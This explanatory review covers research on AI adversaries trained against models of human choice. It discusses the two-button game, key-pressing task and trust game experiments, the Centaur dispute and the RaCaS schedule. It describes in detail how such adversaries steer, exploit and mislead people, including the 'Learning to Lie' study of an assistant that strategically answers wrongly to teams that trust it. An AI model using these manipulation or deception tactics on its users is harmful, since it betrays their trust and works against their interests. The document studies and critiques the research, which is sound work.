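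This is covariate shift, and an optimizer makes it worse than picking schedules at random would. Suppose one schedule would steer real people to the target 68% of the time, and the surrogate predicts this correctly. Another would steer them only 60% of the time, but the surrogate predicts 75%. The adversary will choose the second. Searching many schedules for the highest predicted score tends to select those whose success the surrogate overestimates.

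In the two-button experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary steered its surrogate 76.4% of the time and people 70%. They suggest that the people who provided the training data may have differed from those who took the test, but errors in the surrogate could also explain the gap. When they fitted a surrogate to simulated Q-learners and tested the adversary on actual Q-learners, the rates were 73.8% and 73.4%. So the adversary can work almost as well on its real targets as on the surrogate when the surrogate is good and the population stays the same. The human experiment changed the population, and people are also harder to model than Q-learners, so it can't separate the two explanations.

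A small network, like the one they used, is less likely to behave strangely outside the data, but it may also miss a real habit that the adversary could have found.

A more direct remedy is to collect data on how people respond in the situations the adversary creates. Researchers train an adversary, let people play against it, add those games to the data, refit the surrogate and repeat. Dezfouli and colleagues describe such a loop for designing experiments and conjecture that it will often converge, but they didn't run it. Each round needs a new group of participants. The rounds would at least show whether the gap between the surrogate and people is shrinking, and if it persists with fresh data from the same population, a difference between populations can't explain it.

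It also helps to start with varied data. For the trust game, Dezfouli and colleagues fitted the surrogate to data from 232 people whose partner made random repayments. A random partner is sometimes generous and sometimes mean, so these records probably cover more of the odd situations an adversary might create than records of games between two sensible people would.

The remaining option is to penalize the adversary for straying. Dezfouli and colleagues point to methods from batch reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of records and faces the same difficulty. In a simple version the adversary's score becomes

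target presses − λ × unfamiliarity

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One way to measure unfamiliarity is to fit several surrogates to different parts of the records and see how far their predictions disagree. If one gives the left button 90% and another gives it 40%, the records probably contain little that bears on the case. Choosing λ is delicate. With a very large penalty the adversary never leaves ordinary play, and a weakness that shows up in ordinary play is one that psychologists may well have noticed already.

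Ordinary accuracy scores don't show whether a model of the person is good enough for an adversary to train against. In *MINI-PSYCH-AGENT*, Cao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a separate recurrent network for each of 25 psychological tasks, each with data from more than 500 people. They used the networks to judge how human-like AI agents are in situations that few or no people had reached. On recorded human games, the networks beat random guessing by 38 percentage points on average. But in those tests the networks were given a real person's history at each step, so the scores are little evidence of how well the networks predict human behavior in unfamiliar situations.

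### The dispute over Centaur

The argument over Centaur centres on the difference between predicting a person's next choice and playing like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains this difference with a model that repeats the last choice most of the time. In a game where one button gives a reward more often until, without warning, the other does, this model predicts people fairly well and is wrong mainly on the trials where they switch. But when the model plays on its own, it never learns that the better button has changed.

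Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a two-button game on its own. One button gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the rates swapped after trial 50. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it kept pressing the same button to the end. The original Llama model, which was worse at predicting choices, adapted more naturally. The study compared the models with a simulated learner rather than with people, which weakens the result a little.

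Their second task, the horizon task, did use human data. Players know whether they have one free choice left or six, and people explore more when they have six. Centaur, playing alone, didn't show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur played much like people in the same kind of task, averaging 54.1 points to people's 52.8 and exploring uncertain options to a similar degree. Both reports can be accurate, since Centaur and people can have similar averages but play differently within each game.

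How the surrogate behaves when run on its own matters more than how well it predicts people's choices, because the adversary trains entirely on games in which the surrogate's own choices make up the history. If the surrogate tends to lock on to one button, the adversary needs only to draw the first few presses to the target button and can then assign the other button's rewards at almost any time. It would steer the surrogate very well in simulation but do worse against people, who eventually try the other button. Anyone building a surrogate should therefore first run it on its own and check that it reacts to a change in rewards about as fast as people do.

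Other critics question what Centaur's predictions are based on. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that it beat the specialist models on some tasks even without the task description, and did worse on others when they removed the record of past choices. They conclude that it relies heavily on patterns in the order of people's choices. Liu and Ding (2026), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. When they deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J", Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialist models on all four tasks. When they left only the list of choices, it did so on two. It did worse in every altered version than in the original, so the removed text had helped it to some extent.

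The "J" test seems the least informative. The transcript after the false instruction shows that the person plainly isn't obeying it, so a good predictor of that person ought to ignore it too.

Oh and Gobet tested their models more broadly, on 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "some points", the models did worse than guessing. Removing those details accounted for 75.7% of the information lost in reducing the transcripts to a bare record of choices. This is good evidence against the claim that past choices alone explain the models' success. However, a lack of information should only reduce a model to the level of guessing, so part of the drop may have another cause. The vague transcripts may have been unlike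 anything in training, which would be another case of covariate shift.

None of this answers the criticism from Namazova and colleagues, because a model can depend on rewards when it predicts a real player and still respond too weakly to them when it plays on its own. Oh and Gobet recommend their models for estimating how predictable behaviour is in familiar experiments, and they note that nobody has tested such models on outcomes more extreme than those in the training data.

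### Why a theory search can manage with a worse simulator

Centaur's simulated behaviour nevertheless proved scientifically useful in a September 2026 test. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search for psychological theories with Centaur in place of human participants. The task was to choose between two products described by up to five features, some of which indicated quality more reliably than others. The search began with two well-known theories. In Take-The-Best, people choose the product favoured by the most reliable feature on which the two differ. In Tallying, they choose the product that is better on more features.

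After 25 rounds, the search had produced two new theories, and the researchers tested them on ten human experiments that the search had not used. They measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each product, averaged over all pairs. The new theories scored 0.021 and 0.034, against 0.110 for Take-The-Best and 0.161 for Tallying. The best new theory was typically off by about 14 percentage points, and Take-The-Best by about 33. Two theories from an earlier search with human participants did slightly better, at 0.018 each, but that search had used these same ten experiments. The result comes from a single run on one kind of task.

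Jagadish and colleagues argue that Centaur did not need to be very accurate for their search, because the search used the simulated choices only to compare theories with one another and with the data. Suppose one theory predicts that 80% of people will choose a product and its rival predicts 50%. If the true figure is 75% and Centaur gives 68%, Centaur is off by 7 points, but its figure is still closer to the better theory's prediction. If the theories had predicted 76% and 70%, the same error would have made the worse theory look better.

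An adversary, however, needs accurate probabilities because it acts on them directly. Suppose the surrogate puts the chance of a target press at 80%, so the adversary places a reward on the other button. If the chance for a real player is 73%, the player finds the reward 27% of the time instead of 20%, and each find makes later target presses less likely. These errors compound over 100 trials. They couldn't compound in the product task, because the choices were independent and participants never learned whether they had chosen well.

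The simulator's mistakes also affect the two searches differently. The AI agents in the theory search kept to psychologically plausible mechanisms, and a theory that only described Centaur's quirks would have shown no improvement when tested on people. Jagadish and colleagues accept that such quirks could have shaped the theories, but take the success on human data as a sign that they didn't. An adversary isn't limited to plausible mechanisms and will use any quirk that raises its score.

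Jagadish and colleagues suggest starting with simulated participants and switching to real ones when the theories begin to agree or when the experiments move too far from the simulator's training data. An adversary that is good at finding new weaknesses is likely to move too far from that data early in its own training.

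## Training the adversary and testing it on people

Dezfouli and colleagues finished training their adversaries before people played against them, so the adversaries used only what they had already learned.

### How the adversary learns

The surrogate takes the player's place when the adversary is trained for the two-button game. On each trial, the adversary receives the trial number, the reward counts, the surrogate's stored numbers and its current probability of pressing each button. After the adversary places its rewards, the surrogate picks a button at random according to those probabilities, and the adversary scores a point if the surrogate picks the target button. The surrogate then updates its stored numbers with the result.

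These numbers change on every trial, while the surrogate's weights stay fixed. The surrogate therefore reacts to rewards within a game, as a person would, but it starts every game in the same state, so only the adversary improves from game to game.

For the adversary's own learning, Dezfouli and colleagues used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network supplies the Q values. The simple Q-learning player compares its estimate with one result. The adversary has to count later trials too, so its estimate for an action moves towards

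points scored now + best estimate for the next trial

Suppose that on trial 60 the adversary's network estimates that rewarding only the left button will lead to 28 more target presses. The adversary does so and gets one target press, and the network estimates that the best action on the next trial will lead to 29 more. The total is 30, so training raises the original estimate from 28 towards 30. Over hundreds of thousands of such updates, a good result late in the game gradually raises the estimates for the early moves that led to it.

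During training, the version of the adversary that people later played against took a random action 10% of the time, because if it always took the action it estimated to be best, it might never discover a better one. It also stored up to 400,000 past trials and learned from random samples of them.

The budget affects what the adversary learns, even though the software enforces it. If the adversary has placed none of the other button's rewards by trial 75, the software places one on each of the last 25 trials. Any player who tries the other button then is rewarded every time. Those choices lose the adversary points, so it has a reason to use up some of those rewards earlier. The key-pressing task works the same way, with a fixed number of rare shapes in place of the rewards. The trust game needs no such rule, because a player can't hand back more money than they hold.

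### Closed-loop and open-loop control

The adversaries in the two-button game and the trust game were closed-loop, meaning that they adapted to the player's earlier choices. In the two-button game, for instance, the adversary could respond one way to a player who kept switching buttons and another way to a player who had settled on one.

The adversary in the key-pressing task was open-loop. It received only the trial number and the count of each shape shown so far, so it had no information about how a particular person was doing. It still needed the surrogate in training, because it was scored on the surrogate's mistakes, and it learned a plan that works on the average player.

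Dan and Loewenstein point out that a reactive schedule can always ignore the player's choices and copy the best fixed schedule, so it can't do worse if its model of the player is accurate. This guarantee doesn't hold if the model is wrong. When they trained a reactive schedule on CATIE and tested it on a Q-learner, it steered 52% of choices, about the same as the fixed CATIE schedule's 53%, so the extra information about the player gave it no advantage.

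Open-loop control also lets researchers inspect the whole plan before anyone plays, and it removes the need to send each response to a server and wait for an answer. In the key-pressing task, the pause between trials was too short for this exchange, so Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary in the participant's web browser.

### The two-button game

Dezfouli and colleagues first tried the method on simulated Q-learners, whose rules they knew. They fitted the surrogate to games played by 1,000 of these learners, without using the Q-learning formulas. The resulting adversary had a steering rate of 73.4%, compared with 70% for the neural network that Dan and Loewenstein had trained directly on Q-learners. The method therefore seems to have lost little by inferring the player's rules from data.

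In the test with people, 157 players took part, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The steering rate was 70%, and a rate this far above 50% is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

Chance probably doesn't explain the 6.4-point gap between people and the surrogate (76.4%) either. Judging from the results Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report for the same game, individual players' steering rates had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. If the spread was similar here, the average for 157 players has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

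The 484 people whose data trained the surrogate all played against fixed schedules, so none of them faced an opponent that reacted to their choices. This is a limited problem, because any sequence of presses and results that a reactive adversary produces could also have come from a fixed schedule. But a reactive adversary can make a rare sequence common, and the surrogate may have had few examples of that sequence to learn from.

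To find out how the adversary worked, Dezfouli and colleagues looked at simulated games, where they could see the surrogate's probability of pressing the target before each press. The adversary hid the other button's rewards. It also gave target rewards often at the start and less often once the surrogate had formed a preference, which saved some for later, when the surrogate strayed from the target.

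In one simulated game, the surrogate tended to alternate between the buttons, usually returning to the target right after it tried the other button and found no reward. The adversary placed the other button's rewards on the trials when the surrogate returned to the target, so the surrogate kept missing them. An open-loop adversary couldn't have done this because it doesn't observe the surrogate's choices.

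The adversary trained for Q-learners, by contrast, placed only a few rewards on the target button in the first half of the game and none on the other button, which kept the probability of a target press at around 70% to 80%. A few rewards were enough because a Q-learner's estimate for a button doesn't change while the button goes unpressed, so an early preference for the target tends to last. The adversary placed most of the other button's rewards late in the game and added extra target rewards to offset any that the player found.

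### The swap test

These differences suggest that each adversary had adapted to the kind of player it had trained for. Dezfouli and colleagues checked this by having each adversary play against the other's kind of player. The table shows the steering rates.

| Adversary trained for | Simulated Q-learners | Surrogate for people | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% | not tested |
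| People | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Both adversaries lost most of their effect after the swap, even though both kinds of player learn from rewards.

*Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan) makes clear that both swapped adversaries played only against simulated opponents, so the test shows less about people than it may seem to. The 58.1% is the rate at which the Q-learning adversary steers a model of people. Nobody ran that adversary on people, though doing so would have required only one more group of players.

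Without that group, the published results don't show how much of the steering depends on the surrogate having captured something about people that Q-learning leaves out. If the Q-learning adversary had steered people 58% of the time, as the surrogate predicts, this would account for 12 of the 20 points of steering. If it had steered them 68% of the time, nearly all of the effect would come from ordinary learning from rewards, and the special tactics of the adversary trained against the surrogate would mostly exploit quirks of the network.

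### The key-pressing task

Psychologists call the second experiment's task a go/no-go task. Participants press the space bar for the common shape, such as an orange circle, and hold back for the rare one, such as a blue triangle. The common shape appears on 90% of the 350 trials, which leaves 35 trials with the rare one. (One sentence of the paper says that 90% should be "no-go" trials, which is evidently a slip.)

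The adversary decided only the order of the shapes. It scored a point each time a participant pressed for the rare shape or failed to press for the common one. Because this game is longer, Dezfouli and colleagues trained the adversary with an actor–critic method. One network, the critic, predicts how many errors are still to come. Another, the actor, sets the probability that the next shape will be the rare one. When more errors follow than the critic predicted, the actor becomes more likely to make the same choice in that situation again. The trained adversary chose shapes by probability, so participants didn't all see the same sequence.

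The surrogate was trained on data from 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The 139 new people who faced the adversary made 23% more errors on average than this random group (11.7 against 9.5), but errors were rare in both groups, at 3.3% and 2.7% of trials. Dezfouli and colleagues concede that the effect may look modest but argue that the task is so minimal that any significant change is an achievement. Their argument is fair, since the adversary couldn't alter the shapes, the timing or the instructions.

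People in the random group were more likely to press wrongly for a rare shape later in the task, probably because their attention had faded. The adversary took advantage of this by putting more of the rare shapes towards the end. If the chance of a wrong press for a rare shape is 20% in the first half and 30% in the second, splitting the 35 rare shapes evenly would produce 8.75 wrong presses on average. Putting 10 in the first half and 25 in the second would produce 9.5, even though nobody has become worse at the task.

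By the same arithmetic, putting all 35 in the second half would give 10.5. But if they were clustered at the end, they would no longer be rare there, and people would have to stay alert only briefly. The adversary's plan was a compromise between these two effects.

A psychologist could have seen the same pattern in the random group's results and written an order weighted toward the end by hand. The experiment compared the adversary only with a random order, so it can't show whether the optimization found anything beyond that pattern. A third group given a simple hand-written order would have answered the question.

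The cut-off at 32 errors, which kept only about three quarters of the random group, also affects the comparison. A limit of about this size is reasonable because someone who presses the bar on every trial makes 35 errors. But the experiment also uses errors to measure the adversary's effect, so if the adversary pushed some people from 30 errors to 33, they were excluded and the reported effect is too small. The paper doesn't report how many people were excluded from the adversary's group, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

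### The trust game

The third experiment was a ten-round game between an investor, played by a person, and a trustee, played by the adversary. In each round, the investor received 20 units of money and could send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee could return any part of the tripled sum.

Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, set out the payoffs for this kind of game. If the investor sends a units and the trustee returns r, they earn, in that round:

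Investor: 20 − a + r

Trustee: 3a − r

If the investor sends 10, the trustee receives 30. If the trustee returns a third of that, both earn 20. The investor has the 10 they kept plus the 10 they got back, and the trustee has the other 20.

In general, the investor and trustee earn the same when r = 2a − 10. If the investor sends less than 5, no repayment can make their earnings equal, because the investor is ahead even when the trustee returns nothing. If the investor sends all 20 and gets back 30, both earn 30. Sending money therefore makes both players richer, as long as the trustee returns enough.

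The surrogate was modeled on the choices of 232 people who played with a trustee that made random repayments. These people generally invested more after a larger repayment. In training, the profit-seeking adversary's reward in each round was the amount it kept. The fairness-seeking adversary received no reward until the last round, when it received a penalty equal to the difference between the two players' total earnings.

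The profit-seeking adversary has to decide how much to repay to gain the investor's trust. If it holds 30 units and returns half, it gives up 15. Every extra unit the investor sends later brings it 3, so the repayment is worthwhile if it raises later investments by more than 5 units in total and the adversary can keep the proceeds. Such a repayment makes sense early in the game but not in the last round, when no later investments remain. For this reason, *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) notes that the investor should send nothing in the last round.

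The adversary learned to make large repayments at first, even when the investment was small, then to cut them sharply and return nothing in the last round. With 209 people as investors, it earned significantly more than either the random trustee or the fairness-seeking adversary.

The fairness-seeking adversary played against 155 people and left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the other two trustees did. It also repaid generously early, when investments were small, because it needed larger investments before it could even out the earnings. Later it repaid more in proportion to what it received. When investors sent about 10 units, it returned around 30% of the tripled sum, close to the third that would have been fair.

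The adversary couldn't return exactly a third because it could only return 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If it holds 30 units, returning 25% leaves the investor 5 units behind the adversary, and returning 50% puts the investor 10 units ahead. Two rounds at 25% and one at 50% therefore leave them even. The adversary could use combinations like this because only the totals after ten rounds affected its score.

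The method's success with two opposite goals is good evidence that it is general, but weaker evidence of a flaw in the investors' judgment. Investing more with a trustee who has repaid generously is sensible, and it benefited the investors when the trustee was trained to be fair. Investing in the last round is harder to defend, at least for an investor who cares only about money and has no reason to expect the trustee to be kind.

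The random trustee is also an easy baseline to beat. On average it returns half of what it receives, whatever the investor does, and it may return everything in the last round. A trustee following a simple rule, such as "return half until the last round, then nothing", would probably also earn more than the random one. For the fairness-seeking adversary, a similar baseline would be a program that evens out the players' earnings as far as it can in each round separately. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that the adversaries beat chance but not what training added.

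### Were the comparisons fair?

The paper doesn't report randomly assigning participants to groups in any of the three experiments. The two-button game had only one group, which the researchers compared with an assumed 50%. In the other two tasks, the random groups had to come first because the surrogates were fitted to their data. The people who later faced the adversaries may have differed from the random groups in age, experience with such tasks or the time of day they took part.

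The lack of random assignment matters more when the effect is small. In the two-button game, it seems unlikely that people would have chosen the target side 70% of the time without steering, since that would require a strong prior preference for it. The difference of 2.2 errors in the key-pressing task is much weaker evidence, because a slightly more tired group of workers might make two extra errors without an adversary. Researchers can easily fix this by recruiting new people once the adversary is ready and randomly assigning each one to the adversary or to the random order. They could also have randomly assigned people to the two trust-game adversaries, since both were trained on the same data.

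A smaller problem is that the paper reports using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the groups in the trust game. That test is for paired measurements, such as two scores from the same person. The groups contained different people, so the rank-sum test is the right one. The paper names the rank-sum test for the key-pressing task, so the mistake may be in the wording and not in the analysis.

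All the participants were online workers playing for small sums. In the two-button game, a player who found 25 rewards made 65 cents, including the fee for taking part. In the trust game, each unit was worth a cent and an investor who never sent anything would earn $2 on top of the fee, so trusting the other player put a fairly large sum at risk by the standards of these tasks. The key-pressing task paid nothing for accuracy, so people had no financial reason to stay alert through its 350 trials, and the adversary exploited their lapses of attention. It is not known whether it would still work on people with something to lose.

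The explanation of the two-button result has a further gap. Dezfouli and colleagues showed that the adversary steers people and that it uses certain tactics against the surrogate, but they didn't show that those tactics are what steers people. Perhaps the early run of target rewards accounts for nearly all of the steering in people, and the later timing adds little. Researchers could test this directly by removing one tactic at a time and measuring how far the steering rate falls. The published data at least allow them to check whether players who met a given tactic more often were also easier to steer.

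### Later experiments

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct replication of the three experiments. George and colleagues analysed how adversaries change behaviour in the two-button and key-pressing tasks, but a new analysis can't show whether the original effects would recur in a new sample. Other researchers have adapted the general method in designs that avoid some of the problems above.

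*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested adversaries on 25 teams of three students in a laboratory. Each team answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. Each round, the players discussed their answers and then divided influence points among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, which rewarded it for judging correctly whom to trust.

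For the first ten rounds, the assistant answered correctly 75% of the time. For the other 15, it was an adversary that chose in each round whether to answer correctly. It relied on a model of how the team's trust would change, much as the adversary in the two-button game relied on a surrogate. There was no fixed limit on wrong answers, but each one tended to reduce the team's trust in the assistant, which could do damage only if someone on the team trusted it.

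Musaffar and colleagues compared two models of trust. One was a formula from earlier psychological research, in which trust depends on how often the assistant has been right and wrong. The other was a small neural network fitted to data from the experiment, and it predicted the teams' behaviour more accurately. Adversaries based on either model harmed the teams, but the one based on the network did more harm. Adversaries in the swap test also did better when they had a more accurate model of their opponent.

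Each team served as its own control, so differences between teams can't explain the drop in scores. However, the adversarial rounds always came last, when players may have been tired. A more serious problem is that any assistant that starts giving more wrong answers will lower the scores of a team that has learned to trust it. To show that the adversary's timing matters, the experiment would need a comparison assistant that gives as many wrong answers but in randomly chosen rounds.

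In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained an agent directly on records of human play, instead of having it play against a simulated person. The records came from pairs of people playing a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Dezfouli and colleagues had mentioned this training method, called batch reinforcement learning, as an alternative to their own.

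The records contained no examples of one player deliberately influencing the other. But in some games a player put a plate on the counter, and in others a player picked up a plate that was nearby. By combining the two, the agent could work out that putting a plate near its partner would probably get the partner to serve the soup. The agent's influence was meant to help. In one version of the game, for instance, a soup was worth double if the human partner delivered it, so the agent had to get the partner to do that.

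To limit covariate shift, Hong and colleagues used conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training for overrating actions that nobody in the records took:

α × (log Σ exp(Q) − Q of the recorded action)

The sum runs over all available actions, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the agent gives the recorded action a value of 10 and an untried action a value of 14, the log term is about 14.02 and the bracket is about 4.02. Training reduces the bracket by lowering the value of the untried action and raising that of the recorded one. The agent then takes an untried action only if the evidence for it is strong enough to overcome the penalty.

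This method doesn't use a simulated person, so errors in the simulation can't mislead the adversary. But researchers also can't run thousands of practice games and watch what the adversary does. Dezfouli and colleagues preferred a surrogate partly because they could interpret the adversary's tactics by looking at how the surrogate responded.

The closest thing to a replication of the two-button result comes from the competition the game was designed for. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues entered two versions of a closed-loop schedule. The organizers recruited players on the same website, offered the same pay, and randomly assigned each player to one competing schedule. The two versions steered 70.4% and 69.2% of choices to the target, or 69.8% across all 262 players. So rates of about 70% in this game don't depend on one sample or one laboratory.

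The competition also recorded players' earnings, which Dezfouli and colleagues didn't report. Players who faced the two versions found about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by tossing a coin, while those who faced the other schedules averaged at least 28. Of the 262 players, those who divided their presses fairly evenly averaged 28 rewards and the rest averaged 24.6. Being steered therefore cost a player three or four cents. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues wrote the rules of the schedule that steered them by hand, without any training.

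## Comparing trained adversaries with human insight and automated theory search

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues steered people as far with hand-written rules as Dezfouli and colleagues did with a trained adversary, so it isn't obvious what the training adds. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, optimized schedules steered a Q-learner much better than a common-sense schedule, but only when the optimizer had the learner's exact formulas. Schedules optimized for a different model, CATIE, did slightly worse than the common-sense one. A psychologist's insight might therefore steer people better than an optimizer that relies on an inaccurate model of them.

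### The Choice Engineering Competition

Dan and Loewenstein set up a competition to find out whether "choice architecture" or "choice engineering" works better on people. The economist Richard Thaler had coined the first term for using insights from behavioural economics to influence choices without changing what the options are worth. Dan and Loewenstein proposed the second for doing the same with a quantitative model. For example, an architect who knows that first impressions last might put the target's rewards early, while an engineer can calculate how early to put them from the rate at which an impression fades.

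Researchers submitted schedules for the two-button game, each with a short note on whether it came from a quantitative model or a qualitative principle. The organizers planned two contests, one for fixed schedules and one for programs that react to the player. 3,521 people took part, each playing against a single schedule. The organizers assigned more players to the schedules that were doing well, so they learned much more about the leading entries than about the rest.

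Dan and Loewenstein also saw the competition as a new way to compare models. Researchers usually judge a model by how well it fits recorded choices, with a penalty for complexity, but it's unclear how to measure complexity or how large the penalty should be. Steering avoids this problem because a model that has only memorized old data won't help anyone steer new players. But the steering rate also depends on the optimizer. There are so many possible schedules that a good model can lose because the optimizer settled on a mediocre schedule.

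### How RaCaS steers people

The schedule with the highest steering rate was RaCaS, short for "regularity as carrot and stick". In *Behind RaCaS*, Shani-Narkiss recalls that the idea came from watching colleagues try fixed schedules that he and Amsalem had written. The colleagues kept saying they had figured out the logic, or knew how to get the rewards. The two researchers began to suspect that people enjoy predicting a pattern for its own sake, perhaps even more than the rewards.

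RaCaS gives the target button a pattern for players to discover. During the first 11 trials, every second press on the target brings a reward. Rewards then come every third press, every fourth and, from trial 41, every fifth, before becoming more frequent again towards the end. If the player tries the other button, the pattern stops, and it starts again only when the player returns to the target and stays there. After ten presses in a row without a reward, RaCaS switches to an easier version.

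It also has to place 25 rewards on the other button. It puts them on the trials when the target is due to give a reward, because a player following the pattern will almost certainly press the target then. Any left over go at the end of the game.

RaCaS steered 69.8% of choices to the target, more than any other entry of either kind. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 1.16, which is the average shift (19.8 percentage points above 50%) divided by the standard deviation between players (about 17 points). For comparison, they cite a meta-analysis that put the average effect of nudges at 0.04 after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. This comparison overstates RaCaS's relative strength, because people who are nudged also act on everything else they know and want, while players of the button game have almost no information except the rewards.

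The players who split their choices almost evenly earned a few more rewards than the others, largely because of the final trials. RaCaS often had many of the other button's rewards left by then, and players who were still trying both buttons found them. Players who leaned heavily towards the other button also earned less, so the loss came from neglecting either button, not specifically from following the pattern.

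### Two papers with different winners

The organizers' paper, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, concludes that choice engineering was the most successful approach. *Beyond intuition* (2025), Hebrew University's announcement of the paper, reports that a schedule based on CATIE was the most effective and significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone. The announcement doesn't mention RaCaS, but Shani-Narkiss and colleagues analysed the organizers' data and found that both versions of RaCaS beat every other entry.

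The organizers' conclusion probably concerns fixed schedules, because the rules provided for two separate contests and a CATIE schedule can come first only in a ranking that leaves out RaCaS. The statistical tests in the RaCaS paper imply that the best fixed schedule was used with 601 players and steered about 65% of their choices. If that was the CATIE schedule, a quantitative model won the fixed contest, though RaCaS, a qualitative idea, won the adaptive one. A single ranking of all entries would have put RaCaS first, and RaCaS counts as choice architecture because Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe it as an intuitive attempt to use a qualitative understanding of people.

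RaCaS beat the best fixed schedule by 5 points, but unlike the schedule, it could react to each player. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, that ability alone added 6 points, so the lead doesn't show that insight beats calculation.

Comparing fixed schedules with each other is fairer, and shows only a small gap. *Behind RaCaS* reports that the best of the two researchers' own fixed schedules reached about 64%, not significantly different from the winner. It put the target's rewards early and the other button's late, and hid some of the other button's rewards just after the target gave a reward, on the hunch that people seldom switch right after a win. CATIE may well have beaten the intuitive entries as a group, but the best of them came within about a point of the winning score.

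The two labels also overlap. CATIE's formulas express psychological observations about how people repeat their choices, follow trends and remember similar situations, so its success over Q-learning owes as much to better psychology as to calculation.

Dezfouli and colleagues never tried their Q-learning adversary on people. The competition helps fill that gap, because people there faced schedules based on Q-learning, which did worse than the schedule based on CATIE. This suggests that Q-learning leaves out something that matters for steering people, although the evidence comes from fixed schedules and a weaker search could also explain the difference.

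RaCaS can be compared with another adaptive schedule, the trained adversary, which steered 70% of choices in nearly the same game. If the two groups of players were alike, the samples are large enough that a true difference of more than about 3.5 percentage points is unlikely. The trained adversary therefore did not steer people measurably better than RaCaS, which two researchers designed after watching their colleagues play.

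The adversary did reach that level without anyone having a theory. Dezfouli and colleagues needed records of 484 players and computing power, and they could use the same procedure on the trust game, whereas RaCaS works only on tasks where someone has had an idea. The adversary also independently found two of the tactics RaCaS uses. It rewarded the target button often at first and less often later, and it hid the other button's rewards. Because two unrelated methods produced these tactics, they probably work on people and don't just exploit quirks of a surrogate.

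Running RaCaS against the surrogate would be an easy way to compare them further. If RaCaS steers the surrogate much less than it steers people, the network hasn't learned whatever makes patterns attractive, so an adversary trained on it could not have discovered the trick. If it steers both at similar rates, an optimizer could use the surrogate to tune the intervals in RaCaS, which Shani-Narkiss and colleagues admit they chose somewhat arbitrarily.

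### From a winning strategy to an explanation

RaCaS's success doesn't prove that people are drawn to regularity. Players found roughly 19 rewards in about 70 presses of the target (about 27%) and roughly 6 in about 30 presses of the other button (about 21%). Even a player with no feeling for patterns would have had some reason to prefer the target.

The pattern also makes players predictable, which lets RaCaS hide a reward when it is safe to do so. Regularity might work because people like it, because it improves the hiding, or both. The trained adversary reached the same rate without being told to create patterns, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that regularity improves the hiding.

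Turning a strategy like this into an explanation takes three steps. The first is to state the principle as a claim that could turn out to be false, such as "when two buttons give rewards equally often and players can see every reward, they will still prefer the button that gives rewards at regular intervals."

The second step is to build a version of the strategy that uses only this principle. Here, one button could give a reward on every fourth trial and the other on 25 randomly chosen trials. After each press, the screen would show the results for both buttons. If players chose the regular button 58% of the time, regularity alone would add 8 percentage points in this version. If they chose it 50% of the time, the original effect probably depended on hiding the result of the button they didn't press. A player who notices the pattern can earn more by pressing the regular button exactly when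 a reward is due, so the experimenter would have to separate those presses from presses on trials when the player knows it won't give one.

The third step is to test the principle on new people and in another task, because people may prefer regularity for several reasons. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues list a liking for predictability, a feeling of control and direct reinforcement from correct predictions, and they note that dislike of risk or ambiguity could also explain the result. They suggest asking players how much control they felt, how sure they were about when rewards would come, and whether they can reproduce the pattern. Having people only watch two sequences and then choose one would separate the explanations further, because watching gives them no control that could explain a preference for the regular sequence.

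Even the first step is difficult with a trained adversary, because its strategy is a set of network weights. Someone has to watch it play and guess at the principle. Mullainathan and Rambachan avoid much of this difficulty because their search produces small sets of lotteries, which economists already use to test theories. An economist can see which choices conflict with expected utility theory much more easily than they can interpret an adversary's list of 200 reward decisions.

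### Searching for disagreement

Other methods are designed from the start to produce an explanation. They search for experiments in which rival theories predict different behaviour, so the participant's answer counts against at least one theory.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, used this approach on neural networks that recognize handwritten digits. Many such networks label ordinary digits almost perfectly, so ordinary digits can't show which network sees them the way people do. Golan and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the image until one network saw, say, a 7 and another saw a 3. For two networks A and B, they tried to maximize this score:

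min{ P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7) }

P_A(7) is the probability that network A assigns to a 7 being in the image. Suppose A gives 90% to a 7 and 5% to a 3, while B gives 80% to a 3 and 10% to a 7. The four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, and the score is the smallest, 0.8. If both networks gave 90% to a 7, the last number would be 0.1, so the score could be at most 0.1. The researchers aimed for a score of at least 0.75.

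To show that an image is an adversarial example, researchers need to know its correct label. They usually assume that a very small change to a picture leaves that label the same. A controversial image, which two networks label differently, doesn't require this assumption because the networks can't both be right.

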